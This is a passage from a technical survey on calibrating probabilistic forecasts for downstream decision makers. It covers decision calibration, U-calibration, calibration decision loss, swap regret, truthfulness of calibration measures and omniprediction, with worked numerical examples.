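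The repair raises the forecast probability of an animal to 1 in group 1 and lowers it to 0.4 in groups 2 and 3. The user with the 0.45 threshold now acts only in group 1, as he should. However, each of the four probabilities is still off by 0.05 in groups 2 and 3, because the algorithm shifted both groups by the same amount. A second repair makes the forecast for one of these groups exactly right but makes the forecast for group 1, which was already right, slightly wrong. The algorithm continues until the remaining violations are small enough to ignore.

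### Why the algorithm stops

Each repair reduces the squared error of the forecasts, which is the sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)² over all outcomes, averaged over cases. If the forecasts in a region are off by some average vector, subtracting that vector lowers the mean squared error there by the vector's squared length. Adjusting the forecasts to be valid probabilities never moves them further from the outcomes. In the doctor's example, the squared error falls from 0.71 to 0.53.

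Zhao and colleagues prove that whenever the violation is at least ε, a repair lowers the squared error by at least ε²/K. Squared error can't start above 2 or fall below 0, so the algorithm must stop after at most 2K/ε² repairs, which is O(K/ε²) in the usual notation. For two actions and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 400 repairs. (With sharp boundaries, the factor of K is unnecessary, because the regions' shares of the cases add up to 1. The reduction is then at least ε², and in the doctor's example it is exactly 0.424².)

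A forecaster who always gives the base rates is perfectly decision calibrated, so a method designed only to pass the test could discard all the useful information in the predictor. The decline in squared error also guarantees that Zhao and colleagues' algorithm won't do this, at least by that measure. With a finite sample, both the tolerance and the squared error may exceed their targets by a small margin, which shrinks as the sample grows.

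A lower squared error doesn't guarantee a lower loss for every user. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, give an example with two equally common types of patient. The first type never has the disease and the second always does. Suppose the forecasts for the two types are 0.4 and 0.2, and a correction changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, but a doctor who treats above 0.5 was right about the first type before the correction and is now wrong about both. The correction comes from an earlier method that makes two predictors agree without considering anyone's decisions. The corrected forecasts would fail a test for decision calibration, because they are much too high for the patients this doctor treats and much too low for the patients the doctor doesn't treat.

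### Finding the worst partition

The bound on the number of repairs assumes that the algorithm can find the worst partition at each step. This search is difficult because moving a boundary slightly usually changes nothing but occasionally sends a whole group of cases to the other side. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is hard to use here because it needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

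Zhao and colleagues therefore use a *softmax* relaxation, in which each forecast belongs partly to every region. The share of forecast q that belongs to region a is

exp(q·w_a) / (exp(q·w₁) + … + exp(q·w_K)),

where w₁, …, w_K are adjustable lists of weights. Scaling up the weights makes the boundaries as sharp as one likes, so a predictor that passes the test for all soft partitions also passes it for all sharp ones. The converse may fail, which means the soft test is slightly stricter.

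Because soft regions overlap, a shift in one region affects the errors in the others. The algorithm calculates a K × K table of overlaps and uses its inverse to find shifts that correct all the regions together. The limit of O(K/ε²) repairs still applies. Tang and colleagues point out that a finite sample may not be enough to estimate the inverse reliably when regions overlap almost completely, so they add a stabilising term. They calculate that their version requires data that grows like 1/ε⁴ as the tolerance shrinks, compared with 1/ε⁶ for a finite-sample version of the 2021 method. Their version also covers losses that are not linear in the outcome.

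Neither change guarantees that gradient descent finds the worst partition, so a forecaster can run the algorithm and find no violation even though one remains. In 2025, Gopalan and Hu still listed efficient and meaningful calibration for many outcomes among the field's open questions.

### A fully calibrated forecast for each user

An individual user with K actions loses nothing if forecasts are decision calibrated for K actions rather than fully calibrated, even though decision calibration looks much weaker. Zhao and colleagues show that each such user can turn the forecasts into fully calibrated ones without changing any of their decisions.

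To do this, the doctor replaces the forecast of every patient for whom she would order a biopsy with the average forecast for that group. She does the same for the patients for whom she would not order one. Her new predictor gives only two lists of probabilities. It is fully calibrated, because decision calibration makes the average forecast in each group equal to the frequencies of the outcomes in that group.

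Her decisions stay the same, because expected loss is linear in the forecast. If a biopsy is the best choice at each of several forecasts, it is also the best choice at their average. She therefore has no swap regret, meaning that she couldn't reduce her loss by switching from one action to another every time she takes the first.

This is consistent with the results on how hard full calibration is, because the difficulty comes from the number of distinct forecasts and the doctor needs only two. A clinic with different treatments would need a different pair, or perhaps three or four forecasts, and it couldn't construct them from the doctor's averages. The original predictor has to keep its many distinct forecasts so that every user can group them in their own way.

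### The 2021 experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on two collections of images. One of them, HAM10000, contains about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. They trained a neural network on most of these images and set aside roughly 15% for recalibration and 10% for testing. The network reached about 90% accuracy.

The main measure was the *loss gap*, the difference between the average loss a user expects and the average loss they incur, divided by the length of the user's longest list of losses. One hospital-like user chose between treatment and no treatment, with losses based on medical knowledge. For the other users, the researchers generated 500 loss functions by drawing each entry at random from a normal distribution. These users had three actions in most tests.

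The two baselines were *temperature scaling*, which makes all the forecasts more or less confident by adjusting a single number, and *Dirichlet calibration*, which fits a more flexible formula that transforms the whole list of probabilities. The researchers applied temperature scaling before either of the other methods, so the comparison showed what each added to it.

Before recalibration, the hospital usually lost much more than it expected. Afterwards, its actual and expected losses almost matched. For the random losses, the average and largest gaps between the two fell within about five repairs, and by more than with Dirichlet calibration. The users' actual losses fell only slightly. The network's accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points (±0.08), and its squared error fell by 0.010 (±0.001). With five actions instead of three, the algorithm began to overfit sooner, fitting chance patterns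 in the recalibration images that did not recur in the test images.

The second collection was ImageNet, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs with 1,000 categories. Zhao and colleagues took networks that others had already trained, recalibrated them on 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000 more, using between 10 and 1,000 of the categories. Decision calibration reduced the loss gap for every number of categories tested, but with 1,000 the benefit was smaller, the algorithm needed more repairs, and overfitting was worse. Decision calibration also raised accuracy by 0.30 percentage points on average and lowered squared error by 0.00173. Dirichlet calibration helped with 10 categories, but with 1,000 its loss gap was too large to fit on the chart.

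In the conference version, Zhao and colleagues added a test in which they recalibrated the predictor on clean ImageNet photographs and applied it to corrupted ones. Recalibration still improved both the users' losses and their estimates of those losses. The theory doesn't predict this, since it assumes that the new cases come from the same population as the old ones.

The theory doesn't explain the main results either. No violation can exceed 1.41, but with about 1,500 images, seven diagnoses and three actions, the bound on the estimation error is around 0.9 even without its constants and logarithms. For ImageNet with all 1,000 categories, the bound is 26. These samples were far too small for the guarantee to be informative, so the evidence is only that the repairs worked on images the algorithm had not seen.

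The random losses also limit what the experiments can show about real users. Losses drawn independently for a thousand categories don't reflect the fact that a spaniel is more like a terrier than a truck. The largest gap among 500 random users may also be much smaller than the largest gap among all possible users with three actions, which decision calibration is supposed to control. The hospital experiment is more realistic but covers only one user.

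Later experiments give partial support. Du and colleagues tested a variant of the algorithm that corrects forecasts for a finite list of known losses, using the same two datasets. For skin lesions, they trained two networks with about 88% accuracy and used ten versions of the hospital's loss, each with random noise added. The variant lowered the loss from acting on the forecasts. On ImageNet, where users had ten actions and random losses, it also lowered the loss on test images, while the older method for making two predictors agree sometimes raised it.

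These results concern whether users choose better actions, for which the 2021 experiments found only slight gains. They don't test the main 2021 finding, that users can predict their losses. The task was also easier, because the algorithm had access to the loss functions that Du and colleagues used to evaluate it.

### Averages, and users who see more than the forecast

The guarantees of decision calibration, like those of full calibration, hold on average over a population. Zhao and colleagues point out that a company selling a decision-calibrated model can make a clinic a promise about its patients as a group, but the clinic can't make that promise to each patient.

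Suppose a language model answers 70% of questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.7. A user loses 1 by accepting a wrong answer, nothing by accepting a correct one, and 0.5 by abstaining, or saying "I don't know". This user should accept every answer, and will lose 0.3 on average, as the forecast predicts. But the forecast doesn't help the user find the wrong answers. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models in general, and warns against using calibration to detect individual hallucinations.

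Two decision-calibrated models can even recommend different treatments for the same patient. In a simplified version of an example from Du and colleagues, there are four types of patient, and a doctor treats anyone whose probability of disease is above 0.5:

| Type | Share of patients | Has the disease | Forecast of model 1 | Forecast of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Never | 0.2 | 0.2 |
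| 2 | 10% | Always | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | Always | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 40% | Always | 1 | 1 |

Both models are fully calibrated, since a fifth of the patients with a forecast of 0.2 have the disease, as do all those with a forecast of 1. They are also equally accurate, yet they disagree about one patient in five, so requiring full calibration wouldn't help. Du and colleagues propose finding cases where two models recommend different actions, correcting whichever model has the larger error on them, and repeating until the disagreements are rare. When they did this after decision calibration, the users' losses fell further on both image collections.

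A doctor with both forecasts could do better by treating everyone to whom either model gives a probability of 1. Decision calibration doesn't rule this out, because it compares her best response only with rules that use a single model's forecast. For the same reason, she could also do better by using the patient's age or her own look at the lesion. To protect users who act on such information, the forecasts have to be right within groups defined by patients' features, as well as within groups that receive the same action. Zhao and colleagues leave this extension to *multicalibration*, which requires calibration in every group from a specified collection. They expect the extension to be feasible for inputs as complicated as medical images only with some restriction on how a user's loss can depend on the features.

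## Low regret for users the forecaster does not know

Decision calibration requires forecasts to be right on average across the cases where a user takes the same action. But a user may not mind errors that do them no harm. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore start from regret, asking what a forecaster must do so that no user, whatever their losses, would have been better off acting on the base rate. They study forecasts of a yes/no event, made round by round against an adversary.

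### A good Brier score does not protect everyone

Suppose frost comes on half of all nights. Each evening a forecaster announces either 0 or 1, and is right 80% of the time, both before frosts and before clear nights. Her average Brier score is 0.2, which beats the 0.25 of a forecaster who always gives the base rate of 0.5. The three users from the frost example, who each stand to lose 10 to a frost, fare very differently:

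| User | Threshold | Nightly loss with the base rate | Nightly loss with the 0-or-1 forecasts | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Gardener | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Vineyard | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The nursery owner leaves his vents open whenever the forecast is 0, and frost comes on a fifth of those nights. He would have done better to ignore the forecasts and close the vents every evening. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example in which a bettor at nine-to-one odds wins 0.3 a round by following such forecasts but would have won 0.4 by following the base rate. Choosing a different score does not help, because for any bounded proper loss they construct forecasts that do as well as the base rate on that loss but leave some other user worse off by a fixed amount per round.

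Calibrated forecasts avoid this problem. If a user's losses lie between −1 and 1, their total regret is at most four times the total calibration error. But these users don't need full calibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives 0.25 before every clear night and 0.75 before every frost. The ECE is 0.25, but every forecast lies between the base rate of 0.5 and the outcome, so no user does worse than they would with a constant forecast of 0.5.

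Kleinberg and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which frost comes every night in the first half of the season and never in the second. The forecaster always announces the frequency of frost so far. Her forecasts stay at 1 until the middle of the season and then fall towards 0.5, although no more frost comes, so the ECE is about 0.35. Even so, in a long season, every user's average regret against the base rate is close to zero.

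### U-calibration, one threshold at a time

The *U-calibration error* is the largest regret against the best constant forecast, over all proper losses with values between −1 and 1. For any proper loss, the best constant forecast is the base rate. The U-calibration error grows more slowly than the number of rounds exactly when every user's regret does. It is enough to check users with two actions, even though the definition covers users with any number of actions.

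A trader can buy or sell, at price v, a ticket that pays 1 if frost comes. She buys if the forecast p is above v and sells if it is below. If the forecast is correct, she expects to gain |p − v|. Plotted against p, her expected loss, −|p − v|, is an upside-down V with its point at v. Losses of this kind are therefore called *V-shaped losses*, and there is one for each threshold v.

The gardener's decision is a scaled-up version of such a trader's. If she covers her beds instead of leaving them open, she is 8 better off on a frosty night and 2 worse off on a clear one. A trader with a price of 0.2 who buys instead of selling is 1.6 better off on a frosty night and 0.4 worse off on a clear one. The gardener's regret is therefore always five times this trader's.

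A user with more actions is a combination of traders. The screening clinic from the previous section rules out melanoma below a probability of 0.2, refers the patient between 0.2 and 0.5, and declares a melanoma above 0.5. Referring a patient instead of ruling out melanoma saves the clinic 4 if there is a melanoma and costs 1 if there isn't, which is 2.5 times the stakes of a trader at 0.2. Declaring a melanoma instead of referring saves or costs 1, exactly the stakes of a trader at 0.5. So

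clinic's regret = 2.5 × (regret of the trader at 0.2) + 1 × (regret of the trader at 0.5).

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper loss is a weighted combination of the traders' V-shaped losses, up to terms that do not affect regret. If the loss lies between −1 and 1, the weights add up to at most 2. No user's regret can therefore exceed twice that of the worst-off trader, so checking the V-shaped losses gives the U-calibration error to within a factor of 2. For the 0-or-1 forecaster, a trader with threshold v has average regret 0.2 − v when v is below one half and v − 0.8 when v is above. Her forecasts therefore harm users with thresholds below 0.2 or above 0.8 and help those in between.

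### A forecaster with error of order √T

If the forecaster had to serve one trader at a known price, she could use *Hedge*, a standard learning method. Hedge keeps track of what each action would have earned so far and favours the better one, more strongly as its lead grows. If frost has come with frequency f over n nights, buying every night would have earned n(f − v) and selling would have lost the same amount. Hedge then buys with probability

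1 / (1 + exp(−2n(f − v)/√T)),

where T is the total number of rounds. This keeps the trader's expected regret to order √T.

Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, *ForecastHedge*, works without knowing v. It draws a random forecast that exceeds v with exactly the probability that Hedge assigns to buying at price v, for every v at once. Such a distribution exists because this probability falls as v rises. Every trader who best responds to the forecasts then acts as if she were running Hedge with her own price. A further argument shows that even the worst-off trader, picked after the outcomes are known, has expected regret of order √T. No method can guarantee full calibration at this rate.

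The individual forecasts can look very odd. If T is 10,000 and frost has come on 20 of the first 100 nights, the algorithm says 0 with a probability of 40% and 1 with a probability of 17%. After 5,000 nights with the same frequency, it stays within 0.03 of 0.2 nine times out of ten. By then it tells the gardener hardly anything that she couldn't have worked out by counting frosts. U-calibration protects users from being worse off than with an almanac, and a forecaster can meet it without looking at the sky. (Omniprediction, the subject of the next section, compares users with rules that do use the features of each case.)

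### When users could gain by remapping

The forecaster who gives 0.25 before clear nights and 0.75 before frosts has no U-calibration error, but she wastes her users' money. The gardener covers her beds every night and loses 2 a night, although frost never comes when the forecast is 0.25. If the gardener treated 0.25 as 0 and 0.75 as 1, she would lose only 1 a night on average.

Hu and Wu measure this waste by how much a user's average payoff from acting on the forecasts would rise if each forecast were replaced by the frequency of the event among the cases given that forecast. The *calibration decision loss* (CDL) is the largest such gain over all users with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions they have. It is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

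Correcting the same forecasts may help one user a lot and another not at all. In Hu and Wu's main example, half the forecasts are 0.4, where the true frequency is 0.2, and half are 0.6, where it is 0.8. Someone who takes an umbrella when the probability of rain is at least 0.5 already makes the same choices she would make with the true frequencies. Another user gets 1 for naming the right outcome, 0 for naming the wrong one and 0.61 for saying "I don't know". She always abstains, because under either forecast her expected score for answering is only 0.6. With the true frequencies she would always answer and score 0.8 on average, so she loses 0.19 on average by relying on the forecasts.

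The CDL always lies between ECE² and 2·ECE. Both ends of this range are possible, as two forecasters with an ECE of 0.1 show:

- **Concentrated errors.** Every forecast is just below 0.5 and the true frequency is 0.6. A user who gets 1 for a correct guess always guesses "no" and averages 0.4, when "yes" would have earned 0.6. The loss is 0.2, twice the ECE.
- **Spread-out errors.** The forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and each is 0.1 too low. The same user guesses wrongly only when the forecast is between 0.4 and 0.5, which is a ninth of the cases, and many of those are nearly toss-ups. The loss is about 0.01, close to the square of the ECE.

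Spread-out errors do little harm to any one user, because a forecast misleads a user only if the user's threshold lies between the forecast and the true frequency. Hu and Wu's forecaster can therefore keep the average CDL to order log(T)/√T, although the ECE cannot fall that fast. Suppose 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 values. Each value comes up 100 times, and the frequency of the event may differ from the forecast by about 0.05 through chance alone. For forecasts near one half, the ECE is around 0.04, but a user who guesses "yes" or "no" loses only two or three thousandths. When the outcomes are fair coin flips, no method can get the average CDL below order 1/√T, so Hu and Wu's method is optimal apart from the logarithm.

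A CDL guarantee also limits swap regret, since replacing one action with another every time it is chosen is a coarser change than remapping each forecast separately. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, by Roth and Shi, had independently bounded total swap regret at order k√T for users with k actions. Hu and Wu removed the factor of k, so their guarantee is the same however many actions a user has.

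Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this stronger promise matters when an opponent controls the outcome and could exploit the user's mistakes, but they see no obvious benefit from it in forecasts of something like the weather. The gardener would benefit by no longer wasting 1 a night, though she could also recover that loss herself once she had kept records for long enough. A newcomer, or someone who rarely sees outcomes, lacks the records needed to correct the forecasts.

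### Why a sample cannot reveal the CDL

A forecaster who works round by round can choose a grid of forecasts and reuse its values. Someone who tests an existing neural network cannot choose its forecasts, and the network may never give the same probability twice. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and are perfectly calibrated, so their true CDL is zero. In a finite sample, every forecast appears once. A user whose loss is the squared error could therefore remap each forecast to the outcome that followed it and have zero loss, while the original forecasts have a loss of at least 1/9 each. The sample has a CDL of at least 1/9, however large it is.

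A better estimator would not help, because the CDL is zero when outcomes are random and large when they are fixed in advance, and the two cases look the same until a forecast repeats. Full calibration is hard to test for the same reason.

Gopalan and colleagues propose to restrict the remappings and keep all the users. Their restricted CDL is the most that any user with a bounded proper loss could gain through a remapping from a chosen class. Each remapping in the class defines a yes/no rule, which outputs yes when the remapped forecast is above one half. The amount of data the class requires depends on the *VC dimension* of these rules, the largest number of forecasts that they can label in every possible way.

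*Monotone* remappings never reverse the order of two forecasts. Their yes/no rules all output "yes" above some cutoff, so a rule that outputs "yes" for 0.3 must also do so for 0.4. These rules have VC dimension 1, so a modest sample is enough. Gopalan and colleagues extend this to remappings that may rise and fall, as long as the forecasts mapped above any given level form at most r intervals. This is the broadest class for which they have efficient algorithms.

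Even if we allow only remappings that never increase the distance between two forecasts, no sample size is enough. Such a remapping can stay close to 0.5, slightly above it at some forecasts and slightly below it at others. A user with a threshold of 0.5 changes action each time it crosses 0.5, so the rules can produce any pattern of labels. The same restriction does make a different measure, smooth calibration error, easy to estimate.

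#### Isotonic regression

Many standard ways of correcting a model's probabilities are monotone. *Isotonic regression* fits the best monotone remapping, usually with the *pool adjacent violators* algorithm. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and puts each in its own group, with its outcome, 0 or 1, as the group's value. Whenever a group's value is higher than the next group's, it merges the two and gives the merged group its average outcome. Suppose the forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third cases are out of order, so the corrected forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

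People usually justify this procedure by its squared error. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the single remapping it produces also does nearly as well, for every bounded proper loss, as the best monotone remapping for that loss. They prove similar results for *uniform-mass binning*, which sorts the forecasts into groups of equal size and replaces each forecast with the frequency of the outcome in its group. A company that recalibrates its model by either method therefore doesn't have to know who will use it.

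The guarantee does not cover corrections that would reorder the forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone corrections detect only a general upward or downward bias and miss over- and underconfidence. The claim about overconfidence seems mistaken, because pulling overconfident forecasts towards the middle keeps them in order. The objection holds when the best correction has to reverse the order of two forecasts, for example if the event happens more often at a forecast of 0.6 than at 0.7. In their experiments, a measure that considers only monotone corrections was no longer correlated with swap regret when the best correction was not monotone.

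Their alternative allows every remapping but changes what the user does. The user randomly rounds the forecast up or down to a multiple of 1/m, then best responds to the rounded value. Rounding makes forecasts repeat, so one can estimate their errors from a sample. The measure, *soft-binned CDL*, uses the m that balances the rounding error against the remaining decision loss. A user who rounds this way has swap regret of at most four times the measure. The error in estimating the measure from T cases shrinks like 1/√T, apart from logarithms, compared with T^(−1/3) for ordinary binned ECE. With a million cases, these rates give 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

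### Many outcomes and many actions

These results depend heavily on the event being yes/no. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) points out that the adversary in Hu and Wu's setting has only two losses to choose from, one for each outcome. With four or more outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no family of losses described by finitely many parameters can replace the V-shaped losses. A forecaster can also be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error.

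Low regret against the base rate is still easy to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues achieve a rate of d√T for d outcomes. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* that Luo and colleagues have since reduced it to √(dT), which is optimal. These bounds are slightly weaker than the one for yes/no events because they limit each user's expected regret, but not the expected regret of whichever user turns out to be worst off.

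Swap regret is harder to control. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who has a list of the users she might serve. For each user and action, she keeps her forecasts right on average over the rounds in which that user takes that action. This is enough for low swap regret, for much the same reason as in decision calibration. Ten users with three actions each give 30 such conditions, however many outcomes there are, and the regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

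Roth and Shi removed the need for a list of users. For a yes/no event, the forecasts that lead a user to take a given action always form an interval, so a forecaster who is right on average over every interval gives every user low regret. With three outcomes, these sets are convex regions of a triangle, and there are far more of them. The table gives the total swap regret over T rounds for users with k actions, omitting constants and logarithms.

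| Method | Outcomes | Total swap regret | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Shi | 2 | k√T | None |
| Hu and Wu | 2 | √T | None |
| Roth and Shi | 3 | kT^(5/8) | Running time exponential in a power of T |
| Rivkin and colleagues | 3 | √(kT) | None |
| Roth and Shi | Any number | T^(2/3) | Users respond smoothly to the forecast |
| Rivkin and colleagues | d | d√(kT) | Forecaster knows k; very long running time |

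For three outcomes, Rivkin and colleagues use the fact that best-response regions have straight sides. A user with k actions divides the triangle of possible forecasts into k polygons, which one can cut into smaller triangles whose number is proportional to k. The forecaster therefore only has to be right on average over every small triangle, and there are few enough for a computer to list in polynomial time.

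With more outcomes, the number of pieces grows too quickly, so Rivkin and colleagues list every way a user with k actions could divide a fine grid of forecasts, and they control the total error of each division. The regret bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of divisions, so it stays small. It also contains a factor for how strongly payoffs depend on the outcome, and that factor can grow with d. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound's dependence on k and T matches the best that a single user could achieve with full knowledge of their own losses.

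The result shows that one forecaster can serve all these users without needing many more rounds than each user would need alone, but its running time makes the method impractical. With ten outcomes, three actions and 10,000 rounds, Rivkin and colleagues' bound on the number of divisions is about 10¹¹⁰⁹. They list an efficient version as an open problem.

They also give evidence that some dependence on k is unavoidable once there are more than two outcomes. For any sequence of forecasts, they construct a user with at most 2T actions whose swap regret is half the total squared calibration error. A swap regret bound such as T^0.9 that held for any number of actions would therefore limit the total calibration error to order T^0.95, however many outcomes there were. The best known exponent for full calibration approaches 1 as the number of outcomes grows, so removing k would require a better calibration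 bound than decades of work have produced, though nobody has proved this impossible.

### Does the forecaster still want to tell the truth?

*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes get a much lower U-calibration error by misreporting them. This can happen even though U-calibration, like the other measures in this section, is built from proper losses, which reward a forecaster for reporting the true probability.

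One way to do this is to exaggerate uncertainty. Suppose the true probability of frost is 0.25 on half of 10,000 nights and 0.75 on the other half. An honest forecaster expects 1,250 frosts on the 5,000 low nights, but the actual count typically differs by about 30. If there are 30 too many, a user with a threshold just above 0.25 would have done slightly better by following the base rate of 0.5. The honest forecaster's expected error is therefore of order √T. Suppose a second forecaster says 0.4 and 0.6 instead. No user would have done better by following the base rate unless the frequency of frost on the low nights happened to reach 0.4, or something equally unlikely happened on the high nights, so this forecaster's expected error is almost zero.

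But users are worse off with the rival. Someone who can pay 3 to avert a frost loss of 10 has a threshold of 0.3. With honest forecasts, this user protects only on the high-risk nights and loses 2.75 a night on average. With the rival's forecasts, the user protects every night and pays 3 each time. U-calibration doesn't reflect the difference because the user would also have paid 3 a night by relying on the base rate.

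A second incentive arises because users' actions jump at their thresholds. Suppose the true probability is always very close to 0.5 but moves slightly after each outcome. After a frost, all later probabilities are a little above that night's, and after a clear night they are all a little below. At the end, some threshold lies above the probability on every frosty night and below it on every clear one. A user with that threshold who followed honest forecasts would have protected on every clear night and on no frosty one, and the regret grows in proportion to T. A forecaster who always said 0.5 would have had an error of only order √T.

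In both examples, no user chosen in advance could expect to lose from honesty. Honesty is penalised because the worst-off user is picked after the outcomes are known. Qiao and Zhao prove that any measure that always bounds every user's regret, and gives an error of at most order √T to a forecaster who says 50% for fair coins, must sometimes penalise honesty as heavily as in the second example.

Qiao and Zhao get around this result by assuming that a small amount of random noise, of size c, shifts each true probability. The noise prevents anyone from setting the probabilities as precisely as the second example requires. It does not fix U-calibration, because a forecaster can still lower the measured error by exaggerating uncertainty. They show that an honest forecaster's error can still be of order T^(1/3) when a strategic forecaster's is almost zero.

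For each threshold α, their replacement, *step calibration error*, adds up the outcomes minus the forecasts over all rounds in which the forecast was at most α. The error is the largest absolute value among these sums. The rival who says 0.4 when the truth is 0.25 now has an error of about 750 over the 10,000 nights. A low step calibration error still guarantees low regret for every user, and a forecaster can keep the error to order √(T log T) against any adversary. A low error also limits what users could gain from monotone remappings of the forecasts.

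To make the measure nearly truthful, Qiao and Zhao calculate it on a random half of the rounds and average over all the ways of choosing them. When the outcomes are independent, an honest forecaster's expected error on this measure is at most a constant times the lowest that any forecaster could achieve. When the probabilities are perturbed by noise of size c, the factor is of order √log(1/c), and the bound also has a small additive term. A forecaster trained to minimise this measure can therefore still gain something by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe, but it can't get the near-perfect score that the rival gets under U-calibration.

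## Omniprediction, or one predictor for many loss functions

People usually train a machine-learning model to minimise a single loss, and the model may be of little use to someone with a different loss. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with an outcome that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. It might be the share of a crop that survives the winter. A grower who wants the smallest average squared error should predict the mean, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. (The first version of the paper has 0.45, apparently a slip.) A grower who wants the smallest average absolute error should predict the median, about 0.83.

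Predicting the mean instead of the median raises the average absolute error from 0.38 to 0.43. Predicting the median instead of the mean raises the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.28. The second grower can't work out the median from a prediction of 0.54, because distributions with the same mean can have different medians. If exactly 54% of the crop survived every winter, the mean would be the same but the median would be 0.54.

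The same problem arises for a yes/no event if the model can only produce a simple kind of score, even though the event's probability determines both its mean and its median. Another example in the same paper has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.1 and 1, and an event with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The score x₁ − x₂ is ideal for a user with a threshold of 0.5, because the probability is above 0.5 exactly when x₁ is larger than x₂. The gardener, whose threshold is 0.2, needs to know whether x₁ is larger than a quarter of x₂. If the measurements are 0.1 and 0.5, the probability is 0.17 and she should leave her beds open. If they are 0.6 and 1, it is 0.375 and she should cover them. The score is −0.4 in both cases. Isotonic regression and similar corrections can't help her, because they give cases with the same score the same probability.

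### The definition

One could train a separate model for every user, but that requires knowing each user's losses and going back to the data whenever they change. Gopalan, Kalai and their co-authors proposed to train one predictor that does almost as well as all of those models. Let L be a class of loss functions and C a *benchmark class*, a set of rules that choose an action from the features of a case. C might contain all short decision trees, for example. A predictor p is an *omnipredictor* for L and C, with tolerance ε, if

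E[ℓ(δ_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε

for every loss ℓ in L and every rule c in C. Here δ_ℓ is the best response of a user with loss ℓ. The left side is what the user loses on average by acting on the forecasts, and the right side is what the user would have lost by following c. The inequality has to hold for the rule that suits this particular user best, although the forecaster had to settle on p without knowing who the user was. (The 2021 definition lets the user apply any function of the forecast that depends on the loss. Later papers fix it as the best response.)

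Calibration alone doesn't guarantee omniprediction. Suppose that out of 100 nights, 20 are clear and 80 are cloudy, and frost comes on 16 of the clear nights and two of the cloudy ones. A gardener who covers her beds on clear nights loses 60 over the 100 nights. If she acts on the base-rate forecast of 0.18, she never covers them and loses 180. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but isn't an omnipredictor for any benchmark class that includes the rule "cover when the sky is clear", unless the tolerance is at least 1.2 a night.

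The strength of the guarantee depends on C. If C contains only constant actions, such as covering the beds every night, an omnipredictor ensures that users do no worse than they would with the base rate, as U-calibration does. At the other extreme, the true conditional probability is an omnipredictor for every loss and every benchmark class, but nobody can learn it in general. The interesting benchmark classes are rich enough to contain useful rules and simple enough to learn from.

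### From multicalibration to omniprediction

The first method for building omnipredictors came from research on fairness. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration in 2018 to protect groups for whom a predictor might be badly wrong even though it is calibrated overall. Their definition does not involve losses. Gopalan, Kalai and their co-authors restated it in terms of covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

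Sort the cases into piles by forecast, and let each forecast equal the frequency of the event in its pile. The predictor is multicalibrated for C, up to a tolerance α, if no rule in C has much covariance with the outcome inside the piles:

average over piles of |Cov(c(x), y)| ≤ α for every c in C.

If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this means the event is about equally frequent among members and non-members who receive the same forecast.

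The argument that such a predictor is an omnipredictor looks at one pile at a time. It takes a benchmark rule and simplifies it in three steps, keeping track of how much the loss can rise:

1. In each pile, replace the rule's actions in the cases where the event happens with their average, and do the same for the cases where it doesn't. If the loss is convex, meaning that an average of two actions never loses more than the average of their losses, this cannot raise the loss. Nobody could follow the new rule, because it depends on the outcome, but the argument only needs its loss.
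2. Replace both averages with the rule's average over the whole pile. Multicalibration makes the three averages nearly equal. If the loss is also Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most B when the action changes by 1, it rises only slightly.
3. The rule now takes the same action throughout the pile. The best action of that kind is the best response to the frequency in the pile, which is the forecast.

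The user's loss therefore exceeds the benchmark rule's by at most 2αB. For squared error with actions between 0 and 1, B is 2, so a tolerance of α = 0.01 limits the excess to at most 0.04.

Suppose a pile has a forecast of 0.5 and contains as many clear nights as cloudy ones, and the benchmark rule predicts 0.8 on clear nights and 0.2 on cloudy ones. If frost comes on half of the clear nights and half of the cloudy ones, knowing the sky doesn't improve the forecast. The rule has an average squared error of 0.34, while predicting 0.5 every night has an error of 0.25. If frost comes on 80% of the clear nights and 20% of the cloudy ones, the rule's error falls to 0.16, which is lower than the forecast's 0.25. But then the covariance between the rule's predictions and the outcome is 0.09, so the predictor isn't multicalibrated, and the training algorithm would split the pile into clear and cloudy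 nights.

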